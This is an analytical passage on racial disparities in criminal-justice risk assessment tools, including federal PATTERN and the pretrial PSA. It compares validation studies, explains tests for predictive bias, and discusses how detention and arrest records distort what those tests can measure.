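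Overstatement accounts for only part of the gap in labels. As a rough check, the labels can be merged into two categories, minimum or low and medium or high. White men's recidivism rates were 25.8 percent in the lower category and 71.6 percent in the higher one. At those rates, a group with Black men's 50.0 percent recidivism rate would have about 53 percent of its members in the higher category. Black men had 59 percent there, so overstatement accounts for about 6 of the 21 points between them and white men. A tool with this accuracy would produce the other 15 points from the recorded difference in recidivism. Those 15 points are more than twice the 6.8-point difference in recidivism because the two categories' rates are only 46 points apart, not 100. The calculation suggests that Black men in the federal prisons had too many higher-risk labels, whereas the same calculation for Broward County,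 using white defendants' rates, suggested that Black defendants had too few.

Merging the minimum and low labels also reverses the comparison between Black and white men. Within each label, Black men had lower recidivism than white men, but among men with either label, 27.5 percent of Black men and 25.8 percent of white men reoffended. This reversal, an example of Simpson's paradox, occurs because 32 percent of the white men in the merged category had the minimum label, compared with only 10 percent of the Black men. The cutoff for the extra credits is between low and medium, so someone who looked only at which side of the cutoff men fell on would conclude that the favorable side was slightly too lenient to Black men.

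### The same gap with opposite biases

The usual regression test compares people with the same score, which is finer than comparing people with the same label, since the low label on the men's general tool covers 34 different scores. The National Institute of Justice fitted the same four models that Skeem and Lowenkamp used for the PCRA, with white people as the comparison group. It also converted the race term into an average marginal effect, which is the average percentage-point difference in the predicted chance of recidivism between a group and white people with the same score. A negative number means that the group reoffended less often than white people with the same score, so the tool overpredicted the group's risk relative to white people.

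| Tool | Group | Gap in medium or high labels | Recidivism at the same score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Men, general | Black | +21.1 | −6.6 |
| Men, general | Hispanic | +1.2 | −4.3 |
| Men, general | Native American | +27.3 | +12.5 |
| Men, general | Asian | −12.0 | −9.3 |
| Men, violent | Black | +21.3 | +4.9 |
| Men, violent | Hispanic | +3.3 | +1.3 |
| Men, violent | Native American | +38.9 | +1.4* |
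| Men, violent | Asian | −10.1 | −2.1* |
| Women, general | Black | +1.4 | −7.9 |
| Women, general | Hispanic | −4.6 | −4.4 |
| Women, general | Native American | +5.0 | +11.1 |
| Women, general | Asian | −8.1 | −9.9* |

*Not statistically significant (p > .05). All figures are in percentage points, relative to white people of the same sex.*

The racial gap in labels does not show how far a tool over- or underpredicts risk. Black men were about 21 points more likely than white men to have a medium or high label on both of the men's tools, but the general tool overpredicted Black men's risk by 6.6 points and the violent tool underpredicted it by 4.9. Both tools scored the same men at the same time, largely on the same items.

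The gap in scores between Black and white men was also almost the same on the two tools, at 0.60 standard deviations on the general tool and 0.61 on the violent one. But Black men's recorded rate of general recidivism was 1.16 times white men's, while their recorded rate of violent arrest was 1.9 times as high (24.8 against 13.0 percent). Score gaps of nearly the same size could hardly fit both differences in outcomes. If each violent risk label had corresponded to the same arrest rate for both groups, the share of Black men under each label would have implied a violent arrest rate of 18.7 percent, rather than the recorded 24.8 percent.

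About 65 percent of Native American men had a medium or high label on the general tool, a larger share than in any other group. The labels still understated their recorded recidivism, which was 12.5 percentage points above that of white men with the same score. Among Native American men labeled low, 56 percent recidivated within three years, compared with 55 percent of Black men labeled medium, a label that now carries stricter conditions for using time credits. The general outcome combines arrests with returns to federal custody, and the review does not separate them, so the cause could lie in offending, policing or supervision after release.

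Asian men had the fewest medium or high labels of any group, but the general tool still overpredicted their risk by 9.3 points.

Black and white women come closest to statistical parity on the general tool, with 21.0 and 19.6 percent labeled medium or high. With white women's rates, Black women's labels implied a recidivism rate of 34.0 percent. The observed rate was 26.6 percent, and Black women reoffended less often than white women at every label:

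| Women, general tool | Minimum | Low | Medium | High | Everyone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| White | 7.5% | 38.2% | 58.7% | 71.3% | 34.2% |
| Black | 6.2% | 27.8% | 46.4% | 65.1% | 26.6% |

The near-equal shares hide a different problem from the one in Indiana, where the score predicted arrests less well for Black defendants and overstated their risk mainly at the top. PATTERN ranks Black women by risk about as well as white women, with an AUC of 0.78 for each, but it overstates Black women's risk at all score levels. The general tool also overstates Black men's risk throughout. For them, the interaction between race and score was not significant, which means that the overprediction was a fairly constant shift in the log odds. Black men's AUC was somewhat lower than white men's, 0.75 against 0.80, but a shift of this kind does not affect AUCs.

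Error rates are no better a guide to the direction of the bias. If medium and high labels count as predictions of recidivism, the general tool's false positive rate was 41 percent for Black men and 19 percent for white men. That is roughly the ratio ProPublica reported in Broward, but in Broward the low label understated Black defendants' risk. The false positive rate for Native American men was also 41 percent, although the tool underpredicted their risk. So many of them reoffended that few could count as false positives, and those few often had records similar to those of the men who did reoffend.

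In all these comparisons, "overprediction" means overprediction relative to white people. PATTERN assigns points and labels but does not state a probability, so there is no predicted rate to compare with a group's actual rate. If Black men were the comparison group, the same regression would show that the general tool underpredicted white men's risk by a similar amount. The same score corresponds to different recidivism rates in different groups, and there is no particular reason to treat white people's rates as the correct ones.

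### Differential impact and differential prediction

The table's two columns show what the National Institute of Justice calls differential impact (the gap in labels) and differential prediction (the difference in recidivism at the same score). Of the two, the institute calls only differential prediction "a form of racial bias", since a gap in labels can exist even when a tool predicts equally well for every group.

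People who quote the institute's distinction tend to leave out its point that biased data, such as records of uneven policing, can affect either kind of difference. The institute accepts that it is often difficult or impossible to tell whether a difference in the data is genuine or comes from systemic bias. So differential impact is not evidence for or against bias, and anyone who calls the higher labels accurate is trusting the arrest data. The institute is exploring reconviction as an alternative outcome to arrest.

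PATTERN's general tool for men shows both differential prediction and differential impact between Black and white men. The general tool for women shows differential prediction but almost no differential impact, so it would have passed a check of label shares alone. The institute calls differential prediction its "leading concern" about PATTERN.

Putting prediction first follows the educational testing standards that Skeem and Lowenkamp relied on. It doesn't settle what the agency owes people scored with the men's tools, where correcting the overprediction would still leave a large gap in labels. The institute also stresses that PATTERN has to work for five groups, while most research on fairness in risk tools has compared two. Adjusting the general tool to help Black men would mean lowering their scores relative to white men's, while adjusting it to fit Native American men would mean raising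 theirs.

The overprediction has persisted across several release cohorts. On the general tool, it rose for Black women from 6.9 points among people released in 2018 to 7.9 a year later. It has also grown for Black men, while for Hispanic men it fell from about 6 points to 4.3. The reviewers found similar results in the data for version 1.2, so rebuilding the tool neither caused nor solved the problem. Changes in arrest rates over time may contribute, but they cannot fully explain the overprediction for Black women, which was already present in the data used to build the tool.

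### Small groups

Some of the figures are based on very few people. The review includes 96 Asian women, only one of whom had a new violent arrest, so their AUC of 0.72 on the violent tool reflects how that woman's score compared with the other 95. On the general tool, 10 of the 11 Asian women with a medium or high label reoffended. This positive predictive value of 91 percent is the highest in the review, but its 95 percent confidence interval runs from about 62 to 98 percent.

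The men's groups are larger, but some include very few people with a given risk label. Only 34 Native American men had the minimum label, and 4 of them reoffended. That rate of 11.8 percent is the same as the rate for white men with that label, but the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 5 to 27 percent, so the match is weak evidence that the tool works equally well for both groups at that level. The evidence that the tool underpredicts reoffending among Native American men is much stronger, since it rests on all 1,421 of them and the underprediction shows up strongly at the low and medium labels.

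Statistical significance can mislead here because it depends on group size as well as the size of the error. The general tool's overprediction for Asian women was 9.9 points but missed the usual threshold for significance (p = .058). The violent tool underpredicted for Hispanic men by 1.3 points, which was significant (p = .019) because there were 7,514 of them. The 9.9-point error would matter far more to a prisoner if it were real, but the sample of 96 Asian women is too small to tell.

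The evidence is weakest for the women's violent tool, because only 285 women in the whole sample had a violent arrest within three years. The tool underpredicted Black women's risk relative to white women's by 1.6 points, which was barely significant (p = .039). None of the other differences by race were significant.

### Since the 2024 review

The National Institute of Justice said its next review would cover people released between October 2019 and September 2020, the first group to include people who had real PATTERN scores and may have earned extra credits before leaving. It warned that the pandemic and the unrest of 2020 might have changed releases and arrests in that period. In January 2026, GAO still described the August 2024 review of PATTERN as the most recent, and the Federal Bureau of Prisons' list of official reviews, *AG Reports on FSA*, had no later one. *Revalidation of the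 first step act risk assessment* (Labrecque, Hester and Gwinn, 2025), a journal article, also tests the tool by race, but two of its three authors are the official reviewers, so it is not an independent check on their work.

The Bureau of Justice Statistics' *Federal Prisoner Statistics Collected Under the First Step Act, 2025* (2026) gives newer label shares, for 141,209 people in federal prison at the end of 2024. The share labeled medium or high risk was 59 percent among Black prisoners, 58 percent among American Indian and Alaska Native prisoners, 35 percent among white prisoners and 23 percent among Asian, Native Hawaiian and other Pacific Islander prisoners.

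The 59 percent for Black prisoners matches the figure for Black men released in 2019, but the two are not directly comparable. The newer count covers people in prison at one point in time, so it includes a larger share of people with long sentences than a count of people released in a given year. It also combines men with women, uses one label per person while the review uses separate general and violent labels, and counts Hispanic people within the racial groups. It lists Hispanic prisoners separately as well, and 33 percent of them had medium or high labels. Most of the people counted had not been released, so their labels cannot be compared with outcomes to see whether the overprediction found among the 2019 releases has continued.

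## Local reports on the Public Safety Assessment and other pretrial tools

Counties choose their own pretrial tools, and the local validation studies vary widely. Some report score distributions for each racial group, others report only test results, and one concludes from a sample of 568 people that a tool works equally well for everyone. The racial differences that researchers find vary from place to place even for the Public Safety Assessment (PSA), which is scored the same way everywhere.

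### Nine facts and three scores

The philanthropy Arnold Ventures developed the PSA from about 750,000 cases in nearly 300 jurisdictions. Staff can complete it from records, without an interview. Hamilton (2021), in *Investigating Algorithmic Risk and Race*, calls it the most commonly used pretrial tool in the United States. It produces separate scores for missing court, a new arrest and a new violent arrest. DeMichele, Silver and colleagues, in *Testing Predictive Biases at the Intersection of Race-Ethnicity and Sex*, list the facts behind each score:

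| Fact | Missed court | New arrest | New violent arrest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aged 22 or younger | | Yes | |
| Current charge is violent | | | Yes, with extra weight at 20 or younger |
| Another charge pending | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Earlier conviction | Any | Misdemeanor and felony separately | Any |
| Earlier violent conviction | | Yes | Yes |
| Missed court in the past two years | Yes | Yes | |
| Missed court longer ago | Yes | | |
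| Earlier sentence to jail or prison | | Yes | |

The missed-court and new-arrest scores run from 1 to 6. The violence score has the same range, but the report shows judges only a flag for scores of 4 or higher.

### San Francisco, 2016 to 2019

*Validation of the PSA in San Francisco* (Skog and Lacoe, 2021) covers race most fully among the local reports. It was published by the California Policy Lab, a University of California research institute. California's Senate Bill 36 required the study, which covers 9,881 cases booked between May 2016 and December 2019 in which the defendant left jail before the case ended.

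An appendix gives the number of people at each score by race. The table below converts those counts into shares, treating scores of 4 to 6 as the higher-risk label, as Skog and Lacoe did when they calculated error rates. (The published counts for the violence flag are slightly inconsistent, so its shares are approximate.)

| | Black | White | Latinx |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 3,899 | 2,864 | 2,401 |
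| Missed-court score of 4 to 6 | 29% | 32% | 20% |
| Missed court | 47% | 54% | 48% |
| New-arrest score of 4 to 6 | 54% | 44% | 33% |
| New arrest | 57% | 55% | 55% |
| Violence flag | 16% | 11% | 6% |
| New violent arrest | 23% | 15% | 15% |

Black people were more likely than white people to have a high score for a new arrest and slightly less likely to have one for missing court. A summary that reported only one of the scores could therefore suggest that the PSA gives Black people high scores more often than white people, or slightly less often, depending on which score it reported.

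Skog and Lacoe mostly report success rates, such as the share of people who appeared at every hearing. Turned into failure rates, their results by score are:

| Score | Missed court: Black | Missed court: white | Missed court: Latinx | New arrest: Black | New arrest: white | New arrest: Latinx |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 32% | 34% | 38% | 36% | 32% | 36% |
| 2 | 42% | 47% | 44% | 49% | 47% | 51% |
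| 3 | 48% | 56% | 50% | 55% | 55% | 57% |
| 4 | 51% | 68% | 61% | 60% | 63% | 65% |
| 5 | 66% | 71% | 71% | 67% | 68% | 70% |
| 6 | 61% | 66% | 89% | 71% | 76% | 83% |

The missed-court score failed the regression test for predictive bias. If each score had meant the same for Black people as for white people, 54 percent of Black people would have missed court, the same as the white rate. Only 47 percent did. The gap was largest at a score of 4, where Black people missed court 16 points less often in the regression. (The Latinx rate at a score of 6 comes from only 35 people.)

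The new-arrest score passed the test, with no significant difference in arrest rates between Black and white people at any score, even though the share labeled higher-risk was 10 points larger for Black people. Both results are possible because arrests were common at every score. Among white people, 55 percent of those who scored 3 had a new arrest, as did 63 percent of those who scored 4. If Black people were arrested at the same rates as white people with the same scores, their higher scores would imply only two to three more arrests per 100 people.

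The shares are misleading in a different way for Latinx people, who were less likely than white people to have high new-arrest scores (33 versus 44 percent) but just as likely to have a new arrest. At the same score, their arrest rate was about three percentage points higher than white people's (p = .02). Skog and Lacoe still describe the score as calibrated by ethnicity, but note that there may be some underlying difference.

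They misread their result for the violence flag. They write that among people with the flag, Black people were more likely than white people to avoid a new violent arrest, but in their data 64 percent of each group avoided one. The regression term they rely on measures how much the racial gap differs between people with and without the flag, not the gap among people who have it. The racial difference is among people without the flag, of whom 20 percent of Black people and 13 percent of white people had a new violent arrest.

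The cut point also affects the comparison. Among people with no new arrest, 46 percent of Black people, 33 percent of white people and 24 percent of Latinx people had a new-arrest score of 4 or more. With the cut point at 5, these false positive rates fall to 16, 12 and 6 percent, and the gap between the shares of all Black and white people scoring at or above the cut point falls from 10 points to 3. Nearly a third of Black people scored exactly 4.

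These figures don't show the recommendations judges received. San Francisco's local framework turns the scores into a recommendation for one of three levels of supervision or "Release Not Recommended". Some charges lead to "Release Not Recommended" whatever the score, and others raise the supervision by one level. Overrides like these changed the recommendation for 26 percent of the people in the study, and Skog and Lacoe do not report the recommendations by race.

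### Four tools in California's pilot counties

The Judicial Council of California's *Pretrial Risk Assessment Tool Validation* (2021) covers courts in a state pilot program. The study period, October 2019 to December 2020 for most counties, overlapped with the pandemic. The council began with 134,253 assessed bookings and kept the 23,353 in which the defendant had left jail and the case had closed. Because the study period was so short, cases that closed quickly are probably overrepresented in the sample.

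The council tested a tool for racial differences only when its sample had at least 1,000 people in total and 200 in each group. The PSA and the Virginia Pretrial Risk Assessment Instrument (VPRAI) were the only two of the four tools that qualified. The sample for the Ohio tool from which Indiana took the IRAS-PAT had only 835 people, so the council could not check whether the tool predicted less well for Black defendants in California, as researchers had found in Indiana.

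About nine in ten people in the PSA sample came from Los Angeles County. The council charts the scores by race and notes that Black people received the violence flag proportionately more often than white or Hispanic people. At the same new-arrest score, Black people were less likely than white people to have a new arrest, a new charge filed in court or a new conviction. With the same violence flag, Black people were more likely than white people to have a new violent arrest. Missed court dates did not differ significantly between Black and white people. The pattern for new arrests and filings appeared in one large county but not in another that used the same tool.

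The VPRAI results, mostly from San Joaquin County, resemble Indiana's. White people were the most likely to have the highest label, while Black and Hispanic people more often had middle labels. At low scores, Black people were more likely than white people to miss court or have a new arrest, but at a score of 6 they were less likely to. As in Indiana, a regression without an interaction between race and score did not show most of these differences, and only new violent arrests differed significantly by race.

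The council does not say whether either tool is biased. It reports "some statistically significant differences" and calls for research into what causes them.

### Riverside County's modified Virginia tool

Lovins and Lovins (2016), in *Validation of a Pretrial Risk Assessment Tool*, reached a firmer conclusion from much less data. They studied 568 defendants whom Riverside County's probation department had supervised before trial in 2014 and 2015. They counted a missed court date, a new arrest or a technical violation as failure.

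They first scored everyone on the VPRAI, whose five labels had failure rates of 9.5, 12.2, 28.6, 30.6 and 38 percent. Because some neighboring labels had similar rates, they proposed a shorter tool with five yes-or-no items: pending charges, two or more missed court dates in the past two years, a substance abuse problem, an earlier adult conviction, and less than a year at the current address.

| Label | Score | Share of defendants | Failure rate |
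|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 0 | 14% | 13% |
| Moderate | 1–2 | 58% | 27% |
| High | 3–5 | 28% | 43% |

The new tool's AUC was 0.614, against 0.611 for the VPRAI. The researchers chose the new items and tested them on the same 568 people, which usually makes a tool look better than it is, so the 0.003 gain is not evidence that the new tool predicts better.

Lovins and Lovins conclude that the modified tool separates the three risk levels equally well for white people and people of color. Among those labeled moderate risk, 29 percent of people of color and 24 percent of white people failed. At the low and high labels, the two groups' failure rates were within three percentage points of each other. Lovins and Lovins test for over-classification by checking whether a group gets the high label more often than others, but they don't report the share of each group that received each label, which readers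 need to apply that test.

The evidence is weak in two other ways. Only 10 of the 77 people with the low label failed, so the comparison by race at that label depends on how those 10 are split between the groups. The study also puts Black, Hispanic, Native American and Asian defendants into a single group. In San Francisco, the share of people with high new-arrest scores was much higher among Black people than among white people, and much lower among Latinx people. Had Skog and Lacoe combined Black and Latinx people, the share would have been 46 percent, against 44 percent for white people, which would have hidden both differences.

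### McLean County, Illinois, 2016 to 2020

The Access to Justice Lab at Harvard Law School completed its validation of the PSA in McLean County in November 2020, and a copy went online in September 2025. The validation covers assessments from January 2016 to January 2020. The Lab kept 6,345 cases in which the defendant spent at least a day out of jail before the case ended.

The study includes several tests by race but does not give the share of each racial group that received each label. Its counts of people by race differ between the text and a table. The missed-court and new-arrest scores had significantly lower AUCs for Black people than for white people. At missed-court scores of 1 and 2, the share of people who missed court was 5 to 7 percentage points higher for Black people than for white people. New-arrest rates did not differ significantly by race at any score. Among people without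 the violence flag, the share with a new violent arrest was 1.4 percentage points higher for Black people.

For missed court, the interaction between race and score was 0.82, with a confidence interval from 0.75 to 0.91. The Access to Justice Lab calls this difference small and takes the regression as evidence that the PSA works equally well for Black and white people, although it calls the analysis by race inconclusive in its summary. But 0.82 is the interaction for a single point on the scale, and from 1 to 6 the odds of missing court rise about 23-fold for white people and 9-fold for Black people. In Indiana, Lowder and colleagues found an interaction of 0.80 per point for missed court in 2020 and reported predictive bias. The two scales have different lengths, so the numbers are not strictly comparable, but the results are much more alike than the descriptions of them.

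The Access to Justice Lab had only county records and was still waiting for statewide arrest data. It found new arrests in 15.5 percent of cases, compared with 55 percent in San Francisco, where the researchers had statewide data. The difference in data probably explains part of the gap, but not all of it, since the rate in Kentucky's statewide data is only 10 percent. A score of 4 therefore doesn't correspond to the same arrest rate in every report.

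### Six groups in three counties

With funding from Arnold Ventures, DeMichele and colleagues tested the PSA on groups defined by race, ethnicity and sex in combination. Their data cover 26,336 people who left jail in 2017 and 2018 in two counties in a northwestern state and one in a southeastern state. None of the counties used the PSA then, so the researchers calculated the scores afterwards. They report each group's average scores but not the share of each group that received each risk label.

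In the largest county, the racial gap was mainly among men. On the new-arrest score, Black men averaged 2.74 and white men 2.10, while Black women averaged 2.06 and white women 1.92. Twenty-eight percent of Black men had a new arrest, compared with 21 percent of white men, 19 percent of Black women and 18 percent of white women.

DeMichele and colleagues fitted 36 regression models and found one significant interaction (0.82), for new arrests among Black men in the largest county. The score understated Black men's chance of arrest relative to white men's at the low end of the scale and overstated it at the high end. The researchers conclude that evidence of differential prediction is lacking, and that this supports using pretrial tools.

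That conclusion is too strong for the smaller groups. The researchers required p < .001, the strict threshold that Skeem and Lowenkamp had used for 33,074 people. One of the six groups consisted of 39 Hispanic women from a single county, about eight of whom had a new arrest. Even a large bias would be very hard to detect in a group that small. The only significant interaction was in by far the largest group, 12,393 Black men.

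### The same tool with different biases

The PSA studies compare Black and white people at the same score, so their results can be lined up:

| Study | Scores by race | Missed court | New arrest | New violent arrest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skog and Lacoe, San Francisco | Counts at each score | Black people less often | No significant difference | Black people more often, without the flag |
| Judicial Council, mostly Los Angeles | Charts | No significant difference | Black people less often | Black people more often |
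| Access to Justice Lab, McLean County | None | Black people more often at scores 1 and 2 | No significant difference | Black people more often, without the flag |
| DeMichele and colleagues, largest county, men | Averages | No significant difference | Black men more often at low scores, less often at high ones | Black men more often, just short of the threshold |

For missed court and new arrests, the direction of the difference varies by place, so a county can't rely on another county's finding of neutrality, even for a tool with identical scoring. Only the violence measure is biased in the same direction in every row, understating Black people's chance of a recorded violent arrest relative to white people's. The evidence in the last two rows is modest, but PATTERN's violent tool for men had the same bias.

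### What detention hides

All these studies measure outcomes only among people released from jail before their cases ended. Judges base detention decisions partly on the score and partly on facts the tool doesn't use, so people released with a given score may differ from people detained with the same score.

In an invented example, a county assesses 1,000 people from each of two groups and gives 200 in each group the high label. In both groups, 60 percent of people with the high label and 20 percent of those with the low label would be arrested again if released. Judges release everyone with the low label and half of those with the high label. Among people with the high label, judges have detailed information about group A and release mostly the safer people, but they know little about group B and choose no better than chance.

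| People with the high label | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Assessed | 200 | 200 |
| Would be arrested if released | 120 (60%) | 120 (60%) |
| Released | 100 | 100 |
| Arrested after release | 30 (30%) | 60 (60%) |

A validation study would report that the high label means a 30 percent chance of arrest in group A and a 60 percent chance in group B. The researchers would conclude that the tool is biased, even though the label means the same thing in both groups when everyone assessed is counted. If the judges made different choices, a biased tool could look fair.

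When some people are detained, the outcome rates weighted by label shares also may not add up to the base rate if the shares cover everyone assessed. For group A, the weighted sum is 0.2 × 30 + 0.8 × 20, or 22 percent. The observed rate among the 900 released people is 21 percent, and it would have been 28 percent if judges had released everyone.

San Francisco detained 3,530 of 13,411 assessed people until their cases ended. About 31 percent of the detained people had the violence flag, compared with 12 percent of those released, so the flag was more common among everyone assessed (about 17 percent) than in the validation sample. Judges detained 30 percent of Black people, 26 percent of white people and 22 percent of Latinx people. Skog and Lacoe found that race no longer predicted detention once they accounted for PSA scores, and took this as a sign that the selection did not differ by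 race on the factors they could observe. The invented county would pass the same check, because judges there release half of the people with the high label in each group. The check compares how many people judges release, so it misses the distortion caused by which people they release.

In San Francisco, 55 percent of released people had a new arrest, but the outcomes for detained people are missing. If judges had released everyone, the rate could have been anywhere from 41 percent, if none of the detained people had been arrested, to 67 percent, if all of them had.

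Detention can also make an accurate tool look weak. The Access to Justice Lab points out that judges who use an accurate score well will detain the riskiest of the high scorers, leaving only the safer ones to be counted. The Lab knew of no established statistical method that would solve this problem. DeMichele and colleagues calculated scores after the judges' decisions, so the scores could not have influenced them, but judges still detained people for other reasons.

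A county can publish label shares for everyone it assessed, including people it did not release. Hamilton compares all of Kentucky, where most defendants were white, with Cook County, Illinois, where 83 percent of the 48,318 people in the data were Black. The study uses everyone assessed to measure the racial gap in labels and only released people to test the tool's accuracy. In Cook County, about 74 percent of Black people and 82 percent of white people were released between July 2016 and December 2018, so a table limited to released people would have left out a larger share of Black people than of white people.

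## Arrest records as the measure of risk

Detention prevents researchers from seeing what jailed people would have done if released. Arrest records leave out far more, because most offenses never lead to an arrest. According to FBI figures that Mayson cites, police made arrests in 45.6 percent of the violent offenses they knew about in 2017 and 17.6 percent of the property offenses. Police never learn of many other offenses.

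A new arrest depends on both whether a person offended and whether police caught them. If police arrest the same proportion of offenders in every group, arrest rates understate offending but can still be used to compare groups. If the proportion differs by race, the difference affects the base rates, the label shares and the tests for predictive bias, and an ordinary validation study will not reveal the problem.

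### A calibrated tool in an unequally policed county

In an invented example, a county uses a tool that counts past arrests to score 2,000 people from each of two groups, F and G. Thirty percent of each group then commits a new offense. Police arrest 40 percent of the offenders in F and 60 percent of those in G, as they have for years. People in G therefore have longer records for the same conduct, and more of them get the high-risk label.

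| | Group F | Group G |
|---|---|---|
| Share with the high label | 25% | 50% |
| New arrest, high label | 30% | 30% |
| New arrest, low label | 6% | 6% |
| New arrest, everyone | 12% | 18% |
| New offense, high label | 75% | 50% |
| New offense, low label | 15% | 10% |
| New offense, everyone | 30% | 30% |

The two groups offended equally often, but a person from G with the high label was only two thirds as likely to reoffend as a person from F with the same label. A validation study would contain only the first four rows, where the tool looks perfectly calibrated and G's higher base rate seems to explain why G has twice as many high labels.

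The arrest rate for a label is the reoffending rate for that label times the proportion of reoffenders whom police arrest. Among people labeled high risk, 75% reoffend in group F and police arrest 40% of them, while in group G 50% reoffend and police arrest 60% of them. The study has data only on arrests, so the measured rate is 30% in both groups.

The same four rows could also come from a county where the labels are right. If police there arrested 40 percent of offenders in both groups, G's arrests would imply that 75 percent of its members with the high label reoffended, along with 15 percent of those with the low label and 45 percent of the group overall. Distinguishing the two counties requires information about offending from a source other than the arrest data.

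### Estimating the offenses behind the arrests

*The Progression of Disparities within the Criminal Justice System* (Zilka, Fogliato and colleagues, 2023) took that information from national surveys. The researchers began with court records from Harris County, Texas, which includes Houston, for 1992 to 2012. The records identify each person, so the researchers could assemble individual criminal histories. They drew a random sample of 10,000 people and used the published scoring rules to calculate four scores for each: the PSA's scores for a new arrest and a new violent arrest, the Virginia tool (VPRAI), and version 3 of the British Offender Group Reconviction Scale (OGRS3). They call these four deployed tools, although two of the scores belong to the PSA.

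They first compared Black and white people of the same sex and age band (under 30, or 30 and over) who had similar numbers of arrests for each type of offense. They then repeated the comparison after adding estimated offenses that had not led to an arrest. This took three steps:

1. **Arrest rates.** For drug offenses and drunk driving, they used a survey in which people report their own conduct and arrests. For theft, assault, robbery and sex offenses, they used a survey of crime victims, who describe the offender and report whether an arrest followed. This gave rates by race, sex and age.
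2. **Missing offenses.** They divided each group's arrests by its arrest rate to estimate its total offenses. They multiplied that total by λ, the fraction that they attributed to people already in the database, and subtracted the arrests.
3. **Assignment.** They distributed the missing offenses at random within each group, giving people with more arrests for an offense a greater chance of receiving more of them.

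For example, if a group had 1,000 drug arrests and an arrest rate of 5 percent, its estimated total would be 20,000 offenses. With λ at 1, the researchers would add 19,000 offenses to the group's records, and with λ at 0.4 they would add 7,000.

The resulting histories are partly real and partly synthetic. Zilka and colleagues matched people again, this time on all their offenses, and compared their scores. The table shows how much higher Black people scored than matched white people, as a percentage of each score's range.

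| Score | Similar arrests | Similar estimated offending |
|---|---|---|
| PSA, new arrest | 1.11 | 7.12 |
| PSA, new violent arrest | 0.88 | 4.65 |
| OGRS3 | 0.54 | 4.47 |
| VPRAI | 2.76 | 10.72 |

The abstract gives the ranges as 0.5 to 2.8 and 4.5 to 11.0 percentage points, rounding the largest figure up. These points are percentages of the scale's range, not differences in the chance of arrest or in label shares. On the PSA's 1-to-6 scale for new arrests, 7.12 percent of the range is about 0.36 of a point. An average gap of that size would arise if roughly one in three Black people scored a point higher than a white person with similar estimated offending. The number of labels that would change depends on how many people are just below a cut point.

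The gap grows because the tools count recorded history. If two men have each committed 50 offenses, one in a group with a 10 percent arrest rate and the other in a group with a 20 percent rate, the first will have 5 arrests on average and the second 10. Matching on arrests would pair the second man with someone from the first group who had committed twice as many offenses, and the tool would appear to treat them alike.

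### What the estimate depends on

Zilka and colleagues did not observe the added offenses, so the size of the gap depends on the survey arrest rates. When those rates are higher for Black people, matching on estimated offending will almost inevitably show Black people with longer arrest records and higher scores. The study estimates the size of the gap assuming the rates are right, but it does not test them.

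Several assumptions matter:

- **National rates for one county.** The surveys cover the whole country, and arrest rates vary by place. The surveys also miss some people, such as prisoners, and depend on honest answers. For drug offenses and drunk driving, the rate is the share of self-reported offenders arrested, so each estimated "offense" is closer to a year of offending than to a single act.
- **Who committed the missing offenses.** The main results set λ at 1, which assigns every estimated offense to people who already have a record. That is implausible, since many people offend without ever being arrested. Values of λ estimated from the data produced slightly smaller gaps.
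- **How offenses cluster.** No public data show how strongly a person's arrests predict their undetected offenses, so the researchers had to choose a value and apply it to every group and offense.
- **Incomplete scoring.** The records lacked three VPRAI items: outstanding warrants, length of residence and employment. The researchers also used past drug convictions to score the item on drug abuse. That may have enlarged the VPRAI gap, because drug arrest rates differ by race. Virginia has since changed the tool's weights.

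Zilka and colleagues varied these settings, including λ from 0.3 to 1, and the gap between Black and white people persisted. Its size depended more on the tool than on λ or on how they clustered the offenses. When they multiplied Black people's estimated arrest rates by two, three and five, the gap on the PSA's new-arrest score rose from 7.12 to 8.48, 11.12 and 14.20. They tested only larger disparities, to illustrate the possible harm, so the tests do not show how far the true gap would fall below the published one if Harris County police treated Black and white offenders more equally than the national surveys suggest.

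The added offenses widened the gap mainly among men. On the PSA's new-arrest score, the gap grew by 8.3 points among men under 30 and by 1.7 points among women under 30. The increase among women is within the variation between runs of the simulation. The added offenses changed the gap between Hispanic and white people by less than half a point on every score. This is weak evidence of equal treatment, because the victim survey had too few Hispanic offenders to estimate their arrest rates and the researchers therefore used white rates.

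The study also lacks data on who offended after being scored, which a validation study needs. It shows that people with similar estimated past offending received different scores, but it cannot show how much each label overstates Black people's chance of a new offense.

### Arrests for violence

Skeem and Lowenkamp relied mainly on violent arrests in their study of the PCRA because police have less discretion over them. *On the Validity of Arrest as a Proxy for Offense* (Fogliato, Xiang and colleagues, 2021) tested whether such arrests track offending equally well for Black and white people. It used police reports from 16 states for 2007 to 2016, covering nearly 3.5 million incidents with one victim and one offender, each recorded as Black or white. About three quarters of the incidents were simple assaults.

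Within states, police arrested Black and white offenders at similar rates for murder and rape, but generally arrested white offenders at higher rates for assault and robbery. Most of that difference arose because police agencies with larger shares of Black offenders made arrests in a smaller share of cases. Fogliato and colleagues suggest this may be because agencies put fewer resources into less serious violence against Black victims, and because Black communities with a history of over-policing are less willing to cooperate with police.

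If the same pattern held where researchers tested the risk tools, violent arrests would understate Black people's share of violent offending. This error would be in the opposite direction from the one in drug arrests, and correcting it would raise Black people's estimated risk of violence relative to white people's.

The evidence isn't strong enough for such a correction. The police reports omit offenses that nobody reported, and nearly all Hispanic victims appear in them as white. When Fogliato and colleagues used regression to adjust for the circumstances of each crime, the estimated effect of the offender's race changed direction depending on which crimes they included. They also cite Lantz and Wenger, who found that when Black and white people offended together, police were slightly more likely to arrest the Black offenders. Fogliato and colleagues conclude that even violent arrests are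 a questionable measure of violent offending, since arrest rates also vary widely by place and type of crime. A tool that predicts arrests can severely underestimate the risk of reoffending for some people, such as those who commit sex offenses.

### Prediction as a mirror

Mayson argues that disparities in prediction arise because any forecast assumes that the future will resemble the past. If an event happened more often to Black people in the data, an accurate method will predict it more often for Black people. Removing inputs that correlate with race makes the prediction less accurate without removing the cause. Replacing the tool with a judge does not help, because judges also learn from past cases. Mayson compares a tool to a clear mirror and a judge to a cloudy one.

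This argument relies mainly on Kleinberg and colleagues' result on calibrated scores. A tool that is not calibrated, such as the IRAS-PAT, can give two groups similar labels despite different base rates, so the result does not imply that every method will produce the same disparity.

Mayson calculates that in 2017 the national arrest rate for Black people was at least twice the rate for white people in every crime category except drunk driving, liquor law violations and drunkenness, and about seven times as high for murder and robbery. Mayson identifies two possible sources of these gaps. One is distortion, in which police arrest one group more often for the same conduct, as with marijuana, which Black and white people use at about the same rate. The other is a real difference in offending, which Mayson attributes to segregation and poverty, not to any innate tendency.

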